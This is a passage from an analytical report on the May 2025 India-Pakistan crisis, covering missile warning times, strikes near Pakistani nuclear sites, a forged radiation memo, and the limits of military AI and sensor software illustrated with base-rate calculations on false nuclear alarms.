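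The crew can often work out what type of missile is coming from these measurements. Something flying at 950 metres a second just above the trees is not an airliner, a jet or a SCALP. But the warhead sits inside the missile's body, and a conventional and a nuclear version can have the same shape, speed and flight path. The radiation from a nuclear warhead is far too weak to detect from kilometres away. Better radar or faster software would give Pakistan more time and a surer identification of the missile, but neither would answer Sanaullah's question of whether the warhead was nuclear.

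It is unclear whether a nuclear-armed BrahMos exists. Outlook India and DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* both describe the missile as capable of carrying nuclear warheads, but neither offers evidence that India has fitted it with one. The possibility alone may matter to a Pakistani officer on duty, who cannot rule it out.

He has only context left to go on, and on 10 May much of it pointed to a conventional attack. India had already used BrahMos with conventional warheads on 7 May, and its targets had expanded in steps from militant sites to radars to airfields. But an opening nuclear strike would probably also involve many missiles arriving at many bases at night. Context makes one explanation more likely than another, and an officer who already distrusts India's no-first-use pledge will weigh it differently from one who doesn't.

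The answer also probably made little difference before impact. A crew can fire interceptors and sound an alarm in half a minute, and it would do both whether the warhead was nuclear or conventional. A former official said in 2013 that Pakistan stored its warheads in parts. If it still does, it could not have launched a nuclear reply in 45 seconds. By Sharif's account, Munir called him after a missile had already landed at Nur Khan. So Sharif apparently took no part in the judgment Sanaullah described, although as prime minister he chairs Pakistan's National Command Authority and has the final say on nuclear use.

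A country can usually wait for the explosion, which would leave little doubt about whether the warhead was nuclear. Waiting looks much more dangerous to leaders who fear that the first missile will kill them or stop their orders from getting through. Some in Rawalpindi might have feared this, because the SPD is about a kilometre from the base. The more serious risk was probably in the minutes after impact, if damaged communications or reports of further missiles had persuaded someone that a worse attack was coming.

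### The missile that strayed in 2022

Pakistan had tracked an incoming BrahMos missile once before, on the evening of 9 March 2022, when India launched one by mistake from Sirsa. According to ISSI, a research institute in Islamabad, it flew for 6 minutes and 46 seconds, including 3 minutes and 46 seconds over Pakistan. The whole flight lasted at least nine times as long as the warning Sanaullah described.

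The height of the flight explains most of the difference. CASS, another Pakistani institute, recounts the military's version, in which air defence units tracked the missile from launch, saw it turn suddenly towards the border after 70 to 80 kilometres, and followed it across at 40,000 feet and up to three times the speed of sound. The claim to have tracked it from launch is believable, because Sirsa is about 130 kilometres from the border and, by the formula above, a radar 20 metres high at the border could detect a missile over Sirsa once it had climbed to about 730 metres. The missile can't have kept up three times the speed of sound, however, because it covered 124 kilometres in 3 minutes and 46 seconds, an average of only 550 metres a second.

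Pakistan's spokesman spoke the next day of a supersonic flying object, and a Pakistani security official told Reuters that it was probably a BrahMos. The Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* reported that officials also said the missile was unarmed, but they said so after it had crashed near the town of Mian Channu. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they had learned anything about the warhead from nearly seven minutes of tracking.

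After the launch, India's air force moved to shut down its other missile systems in case they fired too, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). The defence ministry did not explain the launch until 11 March, almost two days later and a day after Pakistan had made the incident public. It wrongly blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August an Indian inquiry instead blamed three officers who had departed from standard procedures, and all three lost their posts, as Kadidal (2022) reported.

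Gluck (2022) noted in *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan* that Pakistan condemned the launch but did not appear to threaten retaliation in public. But BNN Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that Pakistan had come close to firing a missile back.

Circumstances also made restraint easier in 2022 than it would have been in 2025. In March 2022 nobody was expecting a war, and a single missile flew high enough to watch for minutes before landing near a town about 500 kilometres from Islamabad, killing no one. By 10 May 2025 India had attacked on each of the three previous days, and several missiles were arriving at once, one of them heading for a base within 25 kilometres of the capital. Feroz Hassan Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, wrote that changing military doctrines require Pakistan to move suddenly from peace to crisis to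 war. Its officers could reasonably interpret the same track on a screen differently in each of those conditions.

Pakistan would also be more suspicious of India's explanation. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, an essay in the Defence Horizon Journal, compares the two episodes and stresses that both sides have reasons to deceive each other in wartime. It treats the 30 to 45 seconds as an unverified perception, but predicts that fast missiles that might carry either conventional or nuclear warheads will keep shortening the time for decisions. Pakistan would find it hard to believe a call from Delhi saying that one missile was a mistake while others were landing.

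A crisis has some advantages. Crews are at their posts, radar aircraft may be in the air, and by 10 May Pakistan had three days' experience of Indian missiles that turned out to be conventional. But a missile launched by accident during a salvo would look like part of the salvo, and Pakistan would have no reason to wait two days for India to explain.

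## Strikes near nuclear sites and the reading of intent

A country hit by a missile can find out exactly where it landed, and officials are likely to treat the location as a clue to the attacker's intent. Strikes on two places in Pakistan, one confirmed and one rumoured, led to such guesses in May 2025. India certainly struck Nur Khan airbase, a little over a kilometre from the offices of the Strategic Plans Division (SPD). It was also rumoured to have struck the Kirana Hills near Sargodha, where Pakistan reportedly keeps nuclear weapons underground. Officials dismissed that rumour within days, but a retired Indian general partly revived it fifteen months later.

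### Why a hit on an airbase could look like a threat to the nuclear command

The SPD moves Pakistan's nuclear forces and would carry out an order to use them. Destroying it might therefore prevent Pakistan from using its warheads for a time, even if all of them survived.

A former US official who knew Pakistan's nuclear programme told the New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was the decapitation of its nuclear command. The official added that Pakistan could have taken the Nur Khan strike as a warning that India was able to do this, according to The Week's *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US*. The Express Tribune's *Indian attack on Nur Khan base prompted US intervention* (2025) summarised the same New York Times article but wrote that the strike "was reportedly interpreted" that way, whereas the official had only said that it could have been.

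The accuracy of modern missiles helps to distinguish a warning from an attempt to hit the target. Guided missiles normally land within metres of their aim point, so one that lands a kilometre from the SPD was probably not aimed at it. Pakistani officers could reasonably conclude that India had chosen the airbase. But they also learned that India could get a missile past the air defences around the capital, and that it would only have to change the coordinates to hit the SPD next time.

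A decapitation strike would probably have hit several places at once, including the SPD's offices, army headquarters and the main communications sites. India instead hit airfields and radars across Pakistan. At Nur Khan, it hit two vehicles that may have been an air defence post. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker planning to attack the leadership might well destroy air defences first.

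At a press conference on 11 May, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said that after repeated Pakistani drone attacks it "was time to convey some message" by striking "where it would hurt". When he came to Nur Khan, he paused and added, "Mind you: Chaklala is Islamabad." He was therefore claiming to have signalled that India could reach the capital, and he did not mention the nuclear command.

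In his Stimson Center paper on the crisis, Christopher Clary accepts that India knew how sensitive the area was, but argues that striking within a few kilometres of nuclear-related offices is not the same as trying to hit them. Another analyst had asked whether India was knocking on the nuclear door, and Clary answers that it was still several doors away. He also says there is too little evidence to tell whether Pakistan understood the signal as India meant it, so the strike may have looked more dangerous in Rawalpindi than India intended.

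McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, draws on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials. Two former Indian officers insisted that India had not meant the strike on Nur Khan air base as an attack on nuclear facilities. Another said that India hit the target it wanted, and that the nearby nuclear site made the strike "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. These answers are compatible, because the Indian air force had ordinary military reasons to attack a base that is home to Pakistan's tanker aircraft and some of its radar aircraft, and the nearby nuclear site could have been a further reason.

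One of the officers was confident that the strike would not lead to nuclear war, because a nuclear exchange would hurt both sides equally badly. His reasoning is sound only if Pakistan's leaders believed they would survive long enough to have a choice.

McClafferty sorts escalation into three kinds, following a 2008 RAND study. Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a line, and accidental when it results from an unplanned event, such as a technical failure. It is inadvertent when a state does what it meant to do but crosses a line that only its opponent sees. By these definitions India's decision to hit Nur Khan was deliberate escalation, but McClafferty also considers it the most serious risk of inadvertent escalation in the crisis. Pakistan cannot deter India from crossing a line that India does not know about, and it keeps its nuclear threshold vague on purpose.

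There is very little evidence of what Pakistan thought. A senior Pakistani intelligence official told the New York Times that Pakistan saw the strike as a red line because of the nuclear infrastructure nearby. Indian media reported, as Clary mentions in a footnote, that Indian intelligence had intercepted Pakistani communications suggesting fear of further attacks on Pakistan's command system. The two accounts roughly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would normally be between opposing sides, because both sources had a reason to exaggerate Pakistan's alarm. The Pakistani official was explaining why American intervention had been necessary, and the Indian report made India's strike look effective.

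### What alarmed Washington

On 8 May the US vice president, J. D. Vance, told Fox News that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he called Narendra Modi to urge restraint. The New York Times, as summarised by The Week and The Express Tribune, reported that the strike on Nur Khan did the most to change American minds.

The strike on Nur Khan could have deepened US alarm, but it cannot have caused Vance's call to Modi, which came first. CNN reported that US officials received "alarming intelligence" on the morning of 9 May, Washington time, and that Vance called Modi at about noon. That was 9 pm in Pakistan, five and a half hours before the missiles hit Nur Khan at 2:30 am on 10 May. The two events are easy to confuse because it was still 9 May in Washington, at 5:30 pm, when the missiles hit.

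Reuters' account, as Kimball and Liang relay it, fits CNN's better. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had been calling both governments since 6 May. On 9 May he and Vance took a plan for American mediation to President Trump, and Vance then called Modi to warn of a "dramatic escalation". The New York Times reported that Vance suggested alternatives to further strikes, including a possible way out of the crisis, and that Modi did not commit to any of them.

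Nobody has published what the intelligence was. Clary thinks the United States may have detected preparations to launch Fatah missiles, through satellites or intercepts. But it had already watched many conventional missile launches in Ukraine and the Middle East, and he is not sure that a few more would have changed its policy so abruptly. He also speculates that it may have detected a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He bases this on earlier crises, when such signs drew Washington in and Pakistan sometimes seemed to be making them for the Americans to see.

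According to McClafferty, the Wall Street Journal instead reported intelligence suggesting that India had launched a BrahMos at Pakistan. Her chronology puts this before Vance's call, and if that order is right, the missile was not one of those that hit Nur Khan. It would not have been the first BrahMos of the crisis either, as debris indicates that India used them on 7 May. It is therefore unclear why this launch would have raised fears of nuclear war, unless American officials worried that Pakistan might mistake the missile for a nuclear one.

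The next table gives the main events in Pakistani time, mostly from McClafferty's chronology.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 May, 9:00 pm | Vance calls Modi |
| 10 May, about 2:30 am | India hits Nur Khan |
| 7:30 am | Reports that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of its National Command Authority (NCA) |
| About 8:00 am | Rubio speaks to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| 8:45 am | Pakistan's director-general of military operations telephones his Indian counterpart, who is reportedly in a meeting |
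| A few hours after the 7:30 reports | Pakistan's defence minister denies that there is an NCA meeting |
| About 11:00 am | Washington publishes its summary of Rubio's call with India's foreign minister |
| 12:45 pm | The two directors-general speak |
| 3:00 pm | They speak again and agree to stop firing at 4:30 pm |
| 4:55 pm | Trump announces the ceasefire |

Yusuf and Zeb write that Rubio succeeded by telling each government that the other was willing to stop. They also place the alarming intelligence later than CNN does, around when Pakistan began responding to the strikes on its air bases. If they were right, the New York Times' explanation would be more plausible, but CNN's timing came from administration officials and is much more specific.

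India kept firing after Pakistan first asked to talk. General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, has since said that the air chief asked him at that point whether to strike Sargodha, and that he answered, "Go ahead" (The Week, *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?*). He explained that India had decided in advance always to deliver the last strike. A Pakistani officer, not knowing this rule, would have seen India answer a request for talks by bombing an airbase about 10 kilometres from a suspected nuclear store, and could have thought that India was moving on to attack Pakistan's nuclear forces.

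### A meeting announced and then denied

On the morning of 10 May, Reuters reported, citing Pakistan's military, that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority (NCA). A few hours later, Defence Minister Khawaja Asif said that none was scheduled. The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) quotes him as calling nuclear use "a very distant possibility" that people should not even discuss for now.

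Yusuf and Zeb offer a third version, in which Sharif called the meeting and then cancelled it. This would explain most of the disagreement between the other two accounts. The military would be right that Sharif had called a meeting, and Asif would be right that none took place, though wrong if he meant that none had ever been planned. Yusuf and Zeb do not know whether a foreign government asked for the cancellation, but they note that it came when American diplomacy was at its most intense.

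The Week suggests that Pakistan may have been practising brinkmanship, raising the risk of disaster so that others would hurry to end the crisis. The timing is consistent with this, since the news came out half an hour before Rubio spoke to Munir and Pakistan withdrew it once diplomacy was progressing. Pakistan alarmed Washington and could still present itself as responsible. Yusuf and Zeb describe such meetings in general as broad gestures of resolve with no specific threat behind them.

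Confusion is also a good explanation. The military announced the meeting and Asif, a civilian minister, denied it. He may not have known, and Yusuf and Zeb acknowledge that Pakistan's military and civilian officials have not always coordinated what they say in a crisis. Most likely the announcement was a signal and the denial was clumsy, but neither has a documented explanation.

Vance had called Modi more than ten hours before the announcement, so it cannot have been what first worried the Americans. Its effect on India is harder to judge. Rajesh Kumar, a retired air marshal who once commanded India's nuclear forces, writes in a book quoted by The Week that an opponent may miss a nuclear signal that is too subtle and may be provoked by one that is too aggressive. A signal can also become ambiguous when its sender retracts it. An Indian analyst who read Asif's denial could have decided that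 the danger had passed, or that the NCA was meeting in secret. In 2019, by contrast, Pakistan confirmed that the NCA had met.

### Evidence of a change in nuclear alert

No public evidence shows that either country changed the readiness of its nuclear weapons in May 2025. Yusuf and Zeb found no such evidence for Pakistan in any of the crises they studied, and they conclude that there was no notable nuclear signalling in the May 2025 crisis. The New York Times reported that it was unclear whether American intelligence had pointed to a rapid and perhaps nuclear escalation. Clary's suggestion about readiness is the closest any of these sources comes to a specific claim, but he has no observation to support it.

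That is weaker than evidence that nothing happened, because the United States might have seen something and kept it secret. Clary points out that if it did see a change on 8 or 9 May, then Pakistan can alter its nuclear readiness without announcing an NCA meeting. Analysts who watch for such a meeting as their first sign of danger would then be watching for the wrong event.

Public statements are also hard to interpret. In April, Pakistan said it would answer any diversion of its rivers with full force "across the complete spectrum of National Power". Kimball and Liang call this a "not-so-veiled" reference to nuclear weapons, while Yusuf and Zeb call it tangential. Trump later said his government had stopped what could have been "a bad nuclear war", but he was claiming credit for the ceasefire and gave no evidence of nuclear preparations.

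### Kirana Hills: smoke, a forged memo and two denials

The second place is more than 180 kilometres south of Nur Khan. India announced on 10 May that it had struck the Pakistani airbase at Sargodha, and satellite images show craters in the runway there. The Kirana Hills are about 10 kilometres from Sargodha, and reports had long linked the base to an underground nuclear store in the hills. So when videos of smoke rising from hills appeared, many social media users concluded that India had bombed the store.

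In May 2025 the evidence for this was poor. Clary traced the story to false posts about radiation and to unclear videos, of unknown origin, that showed a strike in hilly terrain. At least one of the videos came from another conflict. Some Indian commentators still treated the supposed strike as showing that India could destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons with conventional weapons.

On 12 May a reporter asked Bharti about it. "Thank you for telling us that Kirana Hills houses some nuclear installation," he replied, according to Scroll's *No radiation leak at any Pakistan nuclear facility, says global atomic agency*. He added that India had not known about the installation and had not hit the hills, "whatever is there".

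The following day, accounts on X circulated what looked like a Pakistani government notice, titled "Radiological Safety Bulletin", purporting to confirm a leak at a facility in northern Pakistan. Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* lists several verified accounts that shared it and an article about it by the Indian website OpIndia. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, found inconsistencies and misspellings that pointed to forgery. The notice said Pakistan had informed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, but the agency's website had no announcement. Soch Fact Check added that the notice named a hospital that does not exist and a substance called "Indium 192", probably a mistake for iridium-192, which industry uses to X-ray metal. The notice also dated the leak to shortly after midnight on 11 May, more than seven hours after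 the ceasefire took effect.

On 15 May, an IAEA spokesperson said that, as far as the agency knew, no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked or released radiation (The Week, *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan*, 2025). Kimball and Liang write that on the same day India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said the IAEA should supervise Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

The IAEA's statement addressed only the part of the rumour the agency had been asked about, which was radiation, though many readers thought it settled the matter. A small conventional warhead that explodes on bare rock releases no radiation, so a weapon could have hit the hills without making the statement false. The agency also relied on the information available to it, and it does not inspect Pakistan's weapon stores. The Express Tribune's *IAEA refutes Indian media reports of radiation leak in Pakistan* (2025)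 quotes a slightly broader version given to BBC Urdu, in which the agency said no leak "or incident" had been detected at any nuclear site.

### How a loitering munition hunts for radars

India had sent weapons to Sargodha that could have hit the hills without being aimed there. On 8 and 9 May it attacked Pakistani air defences with loitering munitions, reportedly the Israeli-designed Harpy and the newer, related Harop. Both can search for radars by detecting their emissions.

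A radar has to transmit to detect anything, and its pulses can give away its position. The munition flies to an assigned area and circles there with its receiver on. When it picks up pulses that match a type of radar in its memory, it turns towards the source, dives and explodes. The Harop also carries a camera, so an operator can look for a target and steer the weapon onto it. Searchers in Pakistan also found debris from British-made Banshee target drones, which Clary thinks India probably used as decoys. A decoy can tempt a radar crew to switch on their radar, which gives the munition pulses to follow.

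The crew's best defence is to switch the radar off. A munition that depends on radar pulses then loses its target and has to keep circling. According to Chauhan, the munitions sent to Sargodha could stay in the air for about two hours and would then come down somewhere. At an assumed 200 kilometres an hour, such a weapon would fly 400 kilometres in that time and could cover the distance between Sargodha and the hills in three minutes.

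If Pakistani crews did switch off their radars, as Clary suspects, their caution meant that more munitions ran out of fuel and fell in places nobody had chosen.

A simple calculation shows how likely an accident could be. Suppose that the hills make up 5% of the area the munitions were searching, and that each munition without a target comes down at a random point in it. The chance that at least one of n munitions lands on the hills is

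1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 40% for ten munitions and 64% for twenty. Both the 5% and the numbers of munitions are assumptions, and a real weapon's final dive is not fully random. But India would not have needed extraordinary bad luck to hit the Kirana Hills by accident.

### Chauhan's explanation and Pakistan's answer

Chauhan, by then retired, raised the subject on 25 August 2026 in a talk at the Vivekananda International Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi. He said that India had sent many loitering munitions to look for radars in and around Sargodha before the strikes there. Telangana Today's *Loitering munition may have hit Pakistan’s Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor* (2026) quotes him on a munition that finds nothing: "It must have come and hit one of those hills." He added that this "could be one of the reasons" people had asked about a strike, because Pakistani media had shown pictures of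 smoke coming from the hills.

He seems to have been working out what might have happened. He did not cite a flight record, a signal from the munition or an image taken by India. The only evidence of an impact he mentioned was the smoke, which had started the rumour in 2025, so his remark does not independently confirm that anything landed there. But he also said that India had many such weapons over Sargodha, which makes an accident more plausible than it looked in May 2025.

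Some headlines presented a possibility as fact, including NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026) and The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026). Both also said the drone hit a nuclear facility, whereas Chauhan had spoken of a hill. The identification of the weapon as a Harop seems to be the reporters' own, as it does not appear in the remarks they quote.

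Chauhan presented his explanation as support for Bharti, who he said had "rightly clarified that we did not target Kirana Hills". But Bharti had said India had not hit the hills, which is a different claim. If a stray munition did come down there, Bharti's statement was wrong, though he may well have believed it. Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026) pointed to another contradiction. Bharti had said India did not know of a nuclear installation in the hills, whereas Chauhan said Pakistan's nuclear facilities are there. Bharti's thanks to the reporter sound like a joke, so the contradiction is weaker evidence of deceit than the headline implies.

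On 27 August Pakistan rejected the whole account. "No strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure was compromised," said Tahir Andrabi, the foreign ministry's spokesman, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?*. He dismissed Chauhan's claims "categorically", but his assurance about assets and infrastructure would be true even if a munition had burned a patch of hillside. Both governments have a motive for their version, and Pakistan would not want to admit that an Indian weapon had reached the edge of a nuclear site. An accident is a convenient story for India because it suggests that India can reach the hills without making India responsible for attacking them.

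The rumour combined several claims, and the evidence for each is different.

| Claim | Evidence in May 2025 | Evidence since August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An Indian weapon landed on the hills | Videos of uncertain origin | Chauhan thinks it possible; Pakistan rejects his account |
| India aimed at the hills | None; Bharti denied any hit | None; Chauhan denies it |
| India damaged a nuclear store | None | None; Pakistan denies it |
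| Radiation leaked | A forged notice; the IAEA knew of no leak | Unchanged |

Only the first claim has become more plausible. Fact-checkers were right about the forged notice and the leak, and in May 2025 they had no good reason to believe that anything had hit the hills. But an analyst who marked the entire story "false" would have rejected the possible impact along with the invented radiation. Marking the impact "unsupported" would have been more accurate and would have left the analyst readier to reconsider it when Chauhan spoke.

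### What a point of impact can show

A hit near a nuclear site can result from an attack on the site, a warning, an ordinary attack on something nearby or an accident. To infer intent from the location, an analyst has to compare how likely a hit there would be under each explanation.

Nur Khan's proximity to the SPD is weak evidence of India's intent. India had decided to attack Pakistan's air bases, and Nur Khan is one of the most important, so India would probably have hit it even if the SPD had been in another city. The same is true of Sargodha. Pakistan has put its nuclear offices, stores and probably some of its nuclear-capable aircraft on or near its main bases, so any broad attack on its airfields would include targets close to nuclear sites. At least two of the eleven sites India struck that night were within about 10 kilometres of a place linked to nuclear weapons.

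Other evidence distinguishes better between the explanations. If India had wanted to destroy the nuclear command, Pakistan would have expected more missiles aimed at the SPD itself and attacks on its communications. As McClafferty notes, India also kept its ground forces from threatening an invasion, which suggests it was trying to stay away from one of Pakistan's known red lines. Pakistan could observe some of this within hours, but in the first minutes after 2:30 am it had little evidence besides the location.

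Officials also tend to assume the worst about an ambiguous act when an enemy commits it. McClafferty draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders see their own moves as plainly defensive and so assume that an opponent who says it feels threatened is pretending. India believed it had shown restraint by not striking the nuclear sites. Many Pakistanis already believed that India had invented its justification for attacking, so they had no reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

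A military sometimes chooses a target for reasons that have nothing to do with the enemy. When Chauhan approved the strike on Sargodha, he asked the air chief to find two more targets. One was Skardu, an airfield in the mountains of Pakistan-administered Kashmir, but the weather there turned bad, so the air force switched to Bholari, in the far south. Its missiles wrecked a large hangar, and pictures of the damage became some of the best known of the conflict. Pakistani analysts who asked why India had picked Bholari could not have guessed that it was partly because of bad weather more than 1,000 kilometres away.

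## Software that detects, classifies and combines signals

In May 2025 India already used software for parts of detection and assessment. It had linked its radars in common networks, and its army ran programs that the army later described as artificial intelligence (AI). Most evidence of how well these systems worked comes from the government and the officers responsible for them.

### What the two countries used in May 2025

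The Indian Air Force's network, the Integrated Air Command and Control System (IACCS), merges feeds from ground, airborne, naval and civilian air traffic radars into one picture of the sky, according to Defstrat. During the fighting it assigned threats to units, suggested which interceptor to use and automated some permissions to fire. The army's network, Akashteer, runs from vehicles and monitors the low-level airspace over the battlefield. It entered service in April 2024, and the army had just over 100 of its 455 planned units by early 2025.

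A network like this has to determine whether two radar reports describe the same object. If the reports give nearly the same position and speed, the software merges them into one track. A commander sees two missiles where there is one if the software fails to merge reports of the same missile, and only one where there are two if it merges reports of different missiles.

The Press Information Bureau's *Akashteer* claims that the system "intercepted and neutralised every inbound projectile" on the night of 9–10 May. India's briefing the next morning contradicts this. In the *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR (May 10, 2025)* (Embassy of India, Hanoi, 2025), a spokeswoman says in English that India stopped most of the threats but suffered "limited damage" at four air force stations, and her colleague, speaking in Hindi, adds a fifth, Bathinda. The bureau's claim might be defensible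 if it covered only the targets assigned to the army, but the bureau does not limit it that way.

*Akashteer didn't roar or flash* (Bhatt, 2025), a news agency report, credits Akashteer with "100 per cent accuracy" and quotes an army major who supervised it. The major's words closely match the bureau's text, including the line that the system did not roar or flash but listened, calculated and struck. The two accounts probably share a source, so they count as one claim.

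Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff (2026), analysts outside the government, write in *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* that unconnected networks and slow manual merging of data may have delayed Indian decisions. They quote an Indian colonel who wrote that "data delays persisted", and say India failed to track Pakistani air force assets continuously. But they also call Akashteer a template for fixing these problems.

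A Swiss study summarised by Republic World (2026) is more favourable. According to the study, the two networks let Indian batteries switch their radars on only briefly, which made the batteries harder for Pakistan to locate, and guns and jamming alone brought down more than half of the Pakistani drones. Bilal (2026), in *Analysing the Misreading of Operational Outcomes*, a reply from a Pakistani think tank, points out that the study's author himself considers accurate damage assessment extremely difficult, if not impossible. That doubt also applies to his drone figures.

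The claims about AI come mainly from one briefing in October 2025 by Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run the army's information systems during the fighting. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), the army used about 23 applications to build a shared picture of operations, intelligence and supplies. AI merged data from different sensors and helped assess threats and summarise the previous three hours of fighting. One program, trained on about 26 years of data, tracked Pakistani radars and other emitters by their signals.

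Reports of the briefing differ on the accuracy claimed and what it measured. Rediff quotes Sahni as claiming over 90% accuracy for tracking the emitters. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* gives 94% for predicting where a gun or missile unit would be along the border. The Tribune's headline, *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, applies the 94% to targeting.

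None of these is enough to judge the program. If 10 of 100 map squares contained a gun, a program that reported no guns would be 90% accurate but would miss all 10. A commander would need to know how many guns the program found, how many of its reports were wrong and how close a prediction had to be to count as correct. Sahni's figure is also about equipment on the ground, so it doesn't measure how well the program would identify a missile in flight.

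Pakistan has published less. ARY News' *PAF establishes unique home-grown multi-domain 'Kill Chain'* reports that the air chief praised his force's own "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, but does not link it to any specific AI program. Lalwani and colleagues write that Pakistan relied on Chinese satellites, targeting information and data processing, though this is partly an Indian claim. Sahar Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, describes AI research centres in Pakistan's air force and an AI-enabled exercise called Golden Eagle. The exercise took place in February 2026, so it does not show what Pakistan was using in the May 2025 crisis.

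No public source shows that India or Pakistan uses AI in nuclear warning. For India, Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found almost nothing on the subject of AI and nuclear weapons in official documents. A 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the subject with her. She does report that an Indian laboratory uses AI to speed up production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni. The lack of official information is equally consistent with secret use and with no use.

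The distinction between nuclear and conventional warning may also matter less than it appears to, because a radar network built for conventional air defence would track a nuclear missile too. Khan argues that AI can affect nuclear stability without being part of the nuclear command system.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a program examines the track of each incoming missile and raises an alarm if it classifies the missile as nuclear. Suppose also that 1 incoming missile in 10,000 is nuclear, and that the program raises an alarm for 99% of nuclear missiles and, wrongly, for 1% of conventional ones. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for India or Pakistan.

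Out of a million missiles, 100 would be nuclear and 999,900 conventional. The program would flag 99 of the nuclear missiles and 9,999 of the conventional ones as nuclear. So only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, would be correct, although the program classifies 99% of missiles correctly.

False alarms also accumulate during a long exchange. If one side fires 50 conventional missiles, the chance that the program gives at least one false alarm is

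1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The same result follows from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the alarm is if the missile is nuclear than if it isn't. Here it is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. The rule for updating is

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by the first alarm's likelihood ratio of 99 gives 1 to 101, which is again about 1%. A second alarm that is equally good and fully independent multiplies the odds by 99 again and raises the probability to just over 49%. If the second alarm is a copy of the first, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at about 1%.

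The result depends heavily on the base rate.

| Nuclear share of incoming missiles | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After one alarm and a copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 49% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Someone has to choose the base rate in the left-hand column. Sensors can't measure it, and no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another in war, so there are no past cases to count. A Pakistani officer who trusted India's no-first-use pledge might choose 1 in a million, and a colleague who thought India was planning a disarming strike might choose 1 in 100. After the same alarm, the first officer would put the probability of a real attack at 0.01%, and the second would put it at 50%. If a programmer fixed the base rate years earlier, the officer on duty might not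 know that the percentage on the screen includes a political judgment.

Real sensors are seldom fully independent, because a decoy, a false signal or a software fault can cause errors in two of them at once. The next table varies how often the second sensor gives a false alarm when the first has already given one. The base rate stays at 1 in 10,000, and the second sensor is still assumed to detect 99% of nuclear missiles.

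| Chance that the second sensor repeats a false alarm | Probability after both alarms |
| --- | --- |
| 1% (independent) | 49% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

Even a modest shared weakness removes most of the value of the second alarm.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles (Nazir and Imtiaz, *The Algorithm and the Bomb*). The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. A program that treated the five launches as independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 99, would have raised the odds of an attack from 1:9,999 to about 950,000:1. But all five reports came from one system, so a single fault could explain them all.

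An error rate of 1% is also optimistic for the imaginary program. Since radar cannot reveal the warhead, the likelihood ratio for a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional one may be close to 1, in which case an alarm would add almost no information. The problem is older than AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside. Arms inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, which they could do only because they were standing next to the missiles.

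For half of the program's alarms to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, engineers would need to cut its false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that they had succeeded, they would have to run the program on roughly 30,000 conventional missile flights without one false alarm. Neither country has fired nearly that many missiles, so they would have to use simulations. Pakistan warned in a statement to the United Nations that AI tested in one environment may not work reliably in another, and a simulated war is a very different environment from a real one.

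### Finding damage from satellite images

Software for damage assessment has better training data because it can use images from real wars and disasters. People label buildings in satellite images as damaged or intact, and the software learns to match their labels. The xView2 competition, run by a US defence agency, produced a public collection of about 850,000 labelled buildings from 19 disasters.

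Most methods compare images from before and after an event. *Satellite-based Conflict Damage Detection in Ukraine* (2026) describes a design in which two identical copies of a neural network each process one image, and the program compares their outputs instead of the raw pixels. With good training, the network learns to ignore seasonal changes and longer shadows but detect a missing roof. Other researchers start with a general model and train it further on a smaller set of war images, as Gapp, Henry and colleagues (2026) did for Ukraine in *Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery*.

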